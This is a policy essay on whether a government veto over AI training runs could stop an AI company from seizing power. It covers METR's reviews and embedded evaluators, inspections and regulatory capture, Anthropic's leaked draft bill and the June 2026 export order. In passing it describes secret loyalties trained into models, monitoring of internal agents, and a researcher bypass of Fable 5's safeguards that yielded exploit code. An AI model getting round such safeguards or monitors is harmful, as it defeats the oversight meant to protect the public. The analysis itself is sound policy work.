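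In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published a METR review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

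The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The public version of the report left out examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who relied on the public version would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring.

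METR had much better access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish less of what it learned because Anthropic redacted material that it said could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about what it meant.

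Other companies have let outsiders in too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents operating inside a company without its permission. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks in the summer using deep access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff to find weaknesses in how the company monitored its internal agents.

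All of this work concerns misaligned models or automated research, so it is relevant to power grabs only as evidence of how much outsiders can learn. That evidence is fairly encouraging, because small teams found weaknesses within weeks and were willing to criticise a company whose conclusion they accepted. But the companies cooperated, and they had reason to, because a misaligned model also threatens its developer. The reviewers could mostly assume that the companies weren't trying to mislead them. If the chief executive is the one trying to seize power, that assumption may fail, and an outside reviewer could spend months checking documents written to mislead.

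The reviews also show why the burden of proof matters. METR thought the risk was probably low, but that Anthropic had not shown this. Officials with the same evidence about a company's next model would have to refuse it if the law required the company to prove it was safe, but approve it if the law required officials to prove it was dangerous. Putting the burden on the company would be much better at stopping a power grab, since plans to seize power leave little evidence before training, but it would also give officials grounds to refuse almost anything.

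### Evaluators who work inside the company

An agency could learn more if its people worked at the company every day. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. The commitment covers training processes as well as finished models. This matters for secret loyalties because an evaluator who sees the training data being assembled may notice something that later tests would miss.

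That month Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In it, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge applies to more companies than Amodei's commitment, but it doesn't give government inspectors the right to enter a building.

Anthropic itself chose METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators, and is talking to others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should have relevant expertise, own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do.

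METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides which information falls into those categories. An evaluator who discovered a secret project could therefore tell the public that something was wrong, but might not be able to say what. The evaluators cannot halt a training run or take away an executive's access to a model.

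In the newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

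METR has twice told Anthropic that a risk report was inadequate, which answers part of this criticism. Lack of money is also becoming less of a problem. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, almost five times CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026, though the money may have to last several years. The point about authority is much harder to answer, because the company can end the arrangement, and a chief executive who was about to seize power would have a strong reason to do so. Ending it would at least warn the government, but the warning would help only if officials were ready to act.

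Companies can reasonably cite security when they limit evaluators' access, because every additional person with access to weights or training secrets is another target for thieves. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys to public AI models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government could reduce this risk by vetting evaluators as it vets staff who handle classified material, and by having evaluators work only on machines inside the company.

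Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It has compared the present arrangement with resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the state, and a bank can't make them leave.

### How nuclear inspectors do it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. In 2025 it oversaw 94 reactors at 54 sites, with at least two resident inspectors at each site, or roughly 108 in all. Specialist teams also visit to examine areas such as fire protection and security. The NRC had about 2,800 staff and a budget of more than $900 million for all its work. It recovered most of that money through fees on the companies it regulates.

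| | METR's evaluators at Anthropic | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company | The regulator |
| Number | Six | At least two per site |
| What they can see | Internal tools, much as the company's risk teams do | The whole site, with the same access as regular employees |
| Where their findings go | To the public, after any redactions by the company | To the regulator, which publishes most inspection reports |
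| Who can stop dangerous work | The company | The regulator, by ordering a shutdown |
| Who can end the arrangement | The company | The regulator or Congress |

The number of inspectors inside the company is not the main difference. A typical nuclear plant has two resident inspectors for 500 to 1,000 workers, or one for every 250 to 500. At that ratio, an AI company of 5,000 would need 10 to 20 inspectors, and five such companies would need 50 to 100. At IFP's rate of $350,000 each, 100 inspectors would cost $35 million a year before overheads. That is more than twice CAISI's present funding, but less than Anthropic spends on computing in eight hours.

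Nuclear inspectors rely much more on their legal position. Federal rules require a plant to give them office space and immediate access, and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors normally leave a site after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they watch. They can't close a plant alone, but they report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

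Inspectors stationed permanently at a plant can still miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked at the site. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002.

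AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors in some ways. A reactor's licence sets fixed limits for temperature and pressure, which an inspector can check against the gauges. No comparable reading shows that a model is loyal to one person. A nuclear plant also changes slowly, whereas an AI company may update its internal models every week. The plant's managers don't want an accident, so they and the inspector are usually looking for the same faults. An inspector who suspected a power grab at an AI company would be investigating the people who run it, and would need to see how the chief executive uses the models, including in any project hidden from most of the staff.

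## Whether companies can control the agency that checks them

An inspector may find good evidence that a company is trying to seize power and still lose the argument inside the agency. A veto works only if officials who understand the danger also refuse permission. A rich company can make refusal less likely, mostly by legal means, and it can start years before it applies for permission.

Four kinds of government decision determine how strict a veto is. Lawmakers set the threshold above which a training run needs approval, and they set the agency's budget. The president and the Senate choose the agency's leaders, and officials then decide on each application. A company that gets its way on one of these may not need the others. If the threshold is high enough, for example, the company's runs won't need approval, even if the agency is honest. If a company had an independent 20% chance of getting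 its way on each of the four, it would win at least one 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4).

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (steering what officials discuss), 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews record what experts worried about and don't measure how often companies succeeded.

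*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events through June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled the industry's existing practice became law. Successful lobbying could explain this pattern, but so could ordinary caution among legislators.

### Money in elections

Election spending mainly affects the text of the law and appointments to the agency, because it helps decide which politicians write the law and confirm the agency's head.

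Leading the Future was probably the largest AI-funded committee in the 2026 elections. It is a super PAC, so it can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It opposes most state AI laws and said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own committees for state elections.

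These sums are small for the companies involved. Leading the Future's total for 2025 would have paid for a little over one day of Anthropic's computing in the summer of 2026. A company that expected to gain control of a country could afford to spend a hundred times as much.

It is hard to show that such spending changes results. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on voters' choices in general elections. It did find effects in some primaries, where voters can't simply choose their usual party. Money may therefore matter most when a party picks its candidate.

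The cryptocurrency industry offers the closest precedent. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Both lost. Brown lost by less than four points, but Donald Trump won Ohio by 11, so Brown might well have lost without that spending. In the summer of 2025, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of digital currency.

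A threat can also influence politicians without changing an election result. In November 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Other legislators could see, months before anyone voted, that sponsoring an AI bill might make them targets too.

### Lobbying on the wording of the law

Companies can lobby to change the threshold and the agency's budget directly. In federal disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 respectively in 2024. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, though much of that concerned its other businesses.

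Money helps lobbyists get meetings. In a 2016 experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask congressional offices for meetings with its supporters. When the offices learned that the supporters were donors, senior officials attended three to four times as often. AI companies have a further advantage because officials need them to explain the technology.

SB 1047, California's rejected AI bill, would have let the state seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Lawmakers had already narrowed this power, but Anthropic still called it "a vector for overreach", as quoted in THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

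In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a disclosure law that does not let the government veto training. Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. That is a reasonable basis for supporting a disclosure law, since the law stops a company from abandoning those practices under pressure. But a training veto has to make companies do things they would otherwise refuse to do.

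A single company may also be able to hold up a federal bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites sources who considered the bill from Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar the only one with a chance before 2027. Punchbowl's sources, relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…*, said that disagreements with Anthropic then put the agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, which would have made it stricter. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, and dropping that power would have made the bill weaker. The sources are anonymous and may have had their own reasons to blame the company.

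A company can weaken the agency by lobbying for a smaller agency budget, without opposing the veto in public. A House draft from June would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, according to *A view from DC*, a newsletter from the privacy association IAPP. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much the agency gets. Lobbyists who fail to stop the law can therefore argue for a smaller sum every year, and few voters will notice.

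### Influence inside the agency

Once an agency exists, a company can often influence it most by controlling information. The company can decide which tests to run, which results to emphasise and how to describe a new model. These choices affect individual approvals, because even an independent official has to rely on the evidence available. Companies can also influence the compute threshold if only they know how much compute a dangerous model needs.

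Staff who move between the agency and the industry influence both appointments and approvals. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves are common and don't imply that anyone did a favour. But an official who hopes to work for a company may avoid annoying it, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions.

Evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether officials favor firms that might later hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the prospect of a job in private practice was generally associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because a lawyer who wins difficult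 cases is worth more to an employer. A reviewer at an AI agency might similarly impress a future employer either by finding a hidden flaw in a model or by approving it quickly. A long ban on working for the companies afterward would reduce the incentive to approve models quickly, but it would also make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

### Boeing and the delegation of safety checks

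An agency short of experts can also let the company's own experts do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with Boeing. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, employees paid by Boeing checked parts of the company's aircraft for the FAA.

Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly and contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

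Boeing influenced the FAA in several ways. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. Those officials let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. It also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

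Lobbying by Boeing and other manufacturers had helped persuade Congress to expand delegation in a law that President Trump signed on October 5, 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash. After that crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The FAA had thousands of staff, decades of experience and full legal power to refuse the aircraft, more than any AI agency can expect to start with. Boeing wanted to save time and money, but it did not want its planes to crash. Delegating checks to a company's employees would be much more dangerous if its chief executive wanted to use a model to seize power, because the employees checking the model would answer to the person they needed to catch.

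In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and created penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. These reforms show that a delegated system can recover from capture, but Congress passed them only after two crashes.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It shows what a company that supports regulation may ask for in private. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text that leaves the appropriation and some penalties blank and never names Anthropic, though the company has confirmed that the draft is its own.

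The draft bill covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and would have outside evaluators assess the most powerful ones every 180 days. Developers wouldn't need permission to train them. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

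The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, initially for 45 days. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that no other department or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, explained the reasons for the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's June proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. He said its damage thresholds came from Californian law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't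 be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

The fear of abuse is reasonable. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for more than two weeks, without a hearing like the one the draft would guarantee.

Critics think the draft protects the company at the public's expense. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Mowshowitz argues that when the dangers are this large, the government should be able to stop a model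 first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the company they assess, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports Bullock. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some readings rechecked. They report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that these auditors were 80% less likely to state falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and that the factories then polluted less. An AI law could copy this arrangement fairly cheaply by collecting a fee from each developer and letting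 the agency choose the evaluator.

Anthropic's draft is also weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. That bill would set standards for evaluators and let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Both would override some state AI laws, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a company would have fewer authorities to persuade. If it had a 50% chance of persuading each of two independent authorities to leave it alone, it would have only a 25% chance of persuading both.

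### Whether a gradual power grab would meet the test

The table applies the draft's three conditions to some of the steps by which a company might gain power.

| Step | More than $1 billion or 50 people? | One of the three causes? | Imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making banks and ministries dependent on its models | Possibly | No | No |
| Planning lobbying and propaganda campaigns | No | No | No |
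| Training a secret loyalty into a model | Not by itself | Doubtful | No |
| Reading prosecutors' messages | Unlikely | Yes, a cyberattack | Only shortly before it happens |
| Building armed robots in secret | Eventually | No | Only near the end |
| Hacking military robots to stage a coup | Yes | Yes, a cyberattack | Only shortly before it happens |

Only the last step clearly meets all three conditions, and by then the Commerce Department would have to prepare a case and persuade a judge within days or hours. The company's earlier steps might also have made officials reluctant to bring the case.

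A secret loyalty is the hardest case to classify. If the chief executive gave the model its loyalty, it hasn't escaped its developer's control, though a lawyer could argue that the board had lost control of it to one person. The department would still need to show that more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, were imminent. A model that gives a ministry slightly biased advice doesn't threaten harm of either kind.

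A gradual power grab could also stay below the $1 billion threshold at every step. For example, a company could carry out ten operations that each cost the public $200 million. Lowering the figures to $100 million and five people would help with accidents and cyberattacks but do almost nothing about power grabs, because lost elections and unenforceable court rulings have no obvious dollar value. To cover a power grab, the law would need a separate ground for refusal, such as evidence that a company was concealing a model's loyalties or evading its own board's supervision.

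Anthropic's draft shows how a company could narrow a veto without seeming to oppose it, since a list of three terrible dangers looks strict to anyone who isn't also thinking about a company seizing power. This doesn't show that Anthropic wrote the draft to permit a takeover. The draft's conditions come from laws about accidents and terrorism, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had similar dangers in mind.

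The leak also led the company to change course. Within days Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws and said it was "probably time" to re-evaluate the thresholds. Six weeks later Amodei published the outline that would let the government block training runs. In a post reproduced in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Amodei conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its clause on state laws was too broad. Amodei denied that the company had given up on stricter rules. The criticism worked because the draft became public, but legislators receive plenty of suggested wording that never becomes public.

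### How a veto can keep out rivals

David Sacks, the White House adviser who called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, has made the same charge against Anthropic since at least October 2025, when he said its strategy was based on fear-mongering. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction, was "orchestrated". *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), on the blog Political Wire, suggests more mildly that companies asking for limits may want to block new competitors.

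A licensing system can favor established companies over new ones in several ways. If applying costs a company $50 million a year in lawyers, tests and security, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Delay also costs a new company more. A leading company can sell its existing models while it waits for approval, but a new company that has rented 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each would pay about $650 million for them during a 90-day review, unless it found other work for them. And if the agency relies on a company's record, it will favor companies that have already trained large models, because only they will have one.

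Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them use its models. The company's proposals also exempt small developers. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June covers only companies that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

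Exempting small companies from the licence answers the complaint about startups well, but it answers the worry about power less well. Companies small enough to be exempt are too small to restrain the leading company. A challenger would come under the law just as it became a serious rival, when a delay would help the leader most.

A veto doesn't have to favour incumbents. If the agency refused every training run above a certain capability, the leader would reach the limit first and its competitors could catch up. Lawmakers could also reduce an incumbent's advantage by having the agency charge fees in proportion to revenue, review challengers' applications first and count the leader's existing models when deciding whether another run would give it too much power.

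Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Product liability lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. It would avoid creating a licensing agency that companies could capture, and the risk of large damages might well make developers more careful about accidents. But liability depends on courts that can make the company pay, so it would hardly deter a chief executive who expected the courts to have no power over him or her.

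### Limits on corporate influence

AI companies don't act as a bloc. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing sides in the same elections, and Anthropic's quarrel with Sacks shows that wealth doesn't guarantee a friendly White House. This rivalry helps most against a power grab, because a leading company's competitors would lose a great deal if it succeeded. They have their own lobbyists, and engineers who can explain to officials why an application looks suspicious.

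Rival companies may still agree that the agency should be weak, because all of them gain from a smaller inspection budget or an exemption for internal use. Officials would also have to discount the companies' complaints about one another, since each company has a reason to call every rival's application suspicious.

Voters can counteract some of the money. Stanton quotes an expert who thinks midterm voters sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI". But public anger has more influence over whether a bill exists than over its details, and details such as a threshold or the definition of "imminent" can decide whether a veto works. The public is also unlikely to follow an agency's individual approvals.

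Some officials do resist rich companies for a long time. In September 1960 the drug company William S. Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had just joined the agency. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety, and each request restarted the 60 days. Merrell's representatives contacted Kelsey or her superiors about 50 times.

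In November 1961 thalidomide's German maker withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress abolished the automatic approval of new drugs, so companies had to wait for the FDA's consent. The FDA has kept that power for more than 60 years, although it regulates one of the world's richest industries and now gets much of its money from industry fees.

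Kelsey's superiors supported her, and she had a legal way to keep saying no. Within about 14 months, evidence from countries that had allowed the drug also proved her right. An official who refused a training run to prevent a takeover might never get that kind of proof, because if the refusal worked, no takeover would happen. The company could argue every year that the official had delayed new medicines and caused job losses, and Congress would have to keep funding the agency anyway.

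## Whether a refusal can be enforced

Merrell, whose application Frances Kelsey held up, never sold thalidomide in the United States. But it gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. At the time, the law allowed such trials without the FDA's approval. An AI company could likewise look for something a refusal doesn't cover. It could also ignore the refusal, and the government would then have to make it stop.

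### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

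Officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports.

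Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer that night. Its older models stayed available. A few early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept access to a preview version of Mythos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

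The order treated people inside the company differently from customers.

| Group | From June 12 | From June 26 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 |
| Approved US organisations that defend critical infrastructure | Neither model | Mythos 5 | Both models |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence required for both | Licence required for Fable 5 only | No licence required |
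| Anthropic's staff who are US citizens or permanent residents | No legal restriction | No legal restriction | No legal restriction |

It is less clear how many employees kept using the models. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported in late June that "some" of Anthropic's employees were still barred from them, which implies that others were not. A forum post, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, claims that Anthropic had suspended its own access as well, but the post is by its own description quick and low-confidence. The news report is the better source, and the published terms gave the company no reason to lock out its American staff.

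None of those terms restricted training either. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. A list of headlines in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that it also launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the time access returned. The order may still have slowed development by keeping foreign engineers away from the two suspended models. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that those engineers might include people needed to fix the problem.

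Negotiation ended the dispute. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the two sides talked daily. On June 26 Lutnick cited "significant progress" and let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. The new classifier, which CAISI tested, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also promised the government computing power for official tests and earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

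The suspension may not have prevented much harm. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable. The company was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the release while the government built a system for testing new models (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies. According to Quartz (2026), Sam Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not OpenAI's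 preferred long-term arrangement.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI staff met officials. Axios' *Scoop* of July 8 reported that the administration then agreed to a general release, which OpenAI scheduled for July 9. The request had delayed the public launch by about two weeks. OpenAI had already trained the model, and the reported terms did not limit what its own staff could do with it.

Anthropic turned down a request and then obeyed an order within hours, whereas OpenAI accepted a request without an order. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, although Altman's public explanation was that the government had asked. One forceful order may make later requests much more effective.

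Both companies had good reason to cooperate, because they wanted to keep their customers and expected to get their models back on the market within weeks. A chief executive trying to put the company beyond the reach of the courts has much less to fear from a fine or a prosecution if the plan works. Officials could also check compliance in June by trying to open Fable, but they could not have confirmed so easily that Anthropic had stopped a training run or switched off an internal copy. The two cases are therefore good evidence that an ordinary company will withdraw a product when told to, but very weak evidence about a secret training run by people who have already decided to break the law.

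### The legal basis of an order

The government acted quickly partly because it used a private notice known as an "is informed" letter, which requires no hearing. Officials had mostly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lawyers doubted that export controls fitted this case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person worldwide. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable to running a program without seeing its source code, which the rules don't treat as a release of technology to a foreigner. The official in charge of export controls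 later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. If Anthropic itself had refused to comply and gone to court, a judge might have suspended the order.

Export law would fit a training veto even less well. It could probably keep foreign engineers away from a model's weights, because access to weights comes closer to a transfer of technology than chatting with the finished model does. But when American engineers train a model in an American data centre and use it there, they export nothing. To stop them, the government would need a law written for the purpose, and the law would have to be fairly explicit because the Supreme Court has narrowed agencies' freedom to interpret their own powers.

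### Other means of enforcement

Under such a law, the government would normally start in court. A judge can order a company to stop, fine it for every day it continues and jail executives for contempt. Court orders work slowly against a company that obeys in form only. An injunction that took effect in January 2024 required Apple to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple let them do so but charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting sales. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled 15 months later that Apple had wilfully violated the injunction, and referred the matter to prosecutors. An AI company could finish several large training runs in that time.

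Criminal penalties can deter people who don't share the chief executive's ambitions. Wilful violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison, and a training veto could have similar penalties. An engineer who would earn only a salary if a takeover succeeded, but would go to prison if it failed, has good reason to refuse. This protection weakens as AI does more of the engineering, because AI models can't be imprisoned.

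The government could also enforce a refusal through the company's suppliers. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Amazon's researchers also wrote the report that led to the June order. A cloud provider could cut off a customer within minutes of receiving a court order, but a company that owns its data centres has no provider that could do this.

Those data centres still need electricity, and officials could order the utility to disconnect them. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to be able to shut down when the grid is short of power. Many sites will therefore have the equipment for a quick disconnection, though the law covers grid emergencies and not companies that defy a government order. Some data centres could keep running on gas turbines or batteries on the site. Cutting the power would also shut down everything else in the building,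 which might include access to a hospital's records.

Refusing to let a company buy more chips is less drastic, but it takes much longer to have an effect. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found, a company that bought no chips for a year would end it with about 38% of the capacity it would otherwise have had (1 ÷ 2.6). That would seriously hurt a company in a long commercial race, but all its existing chips would still work.

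Seizure is the last resort. Federal agents can take servers as evidence if they persuade a judge that someone has committed a crime, but taking over a whole company is legally harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without Congress. A seizure might also come too late, since the weights of a model with a trillion parameters fit on a portable drive and agents would have to find every copy.

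### When the government needs the company

All these measures depend on officials being willing to use them, and officials will be less willing if the government relies on the company's models. The US government quickly began to rely on such models. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. The price made it easy for agencies to start using the models, but they will find it harder to stop once their daily work depends on them.

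The clearest evidence comes from the dispute that began in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the military use of Claude. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department had expelled the company "forever" three months earlier. That same week, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026).

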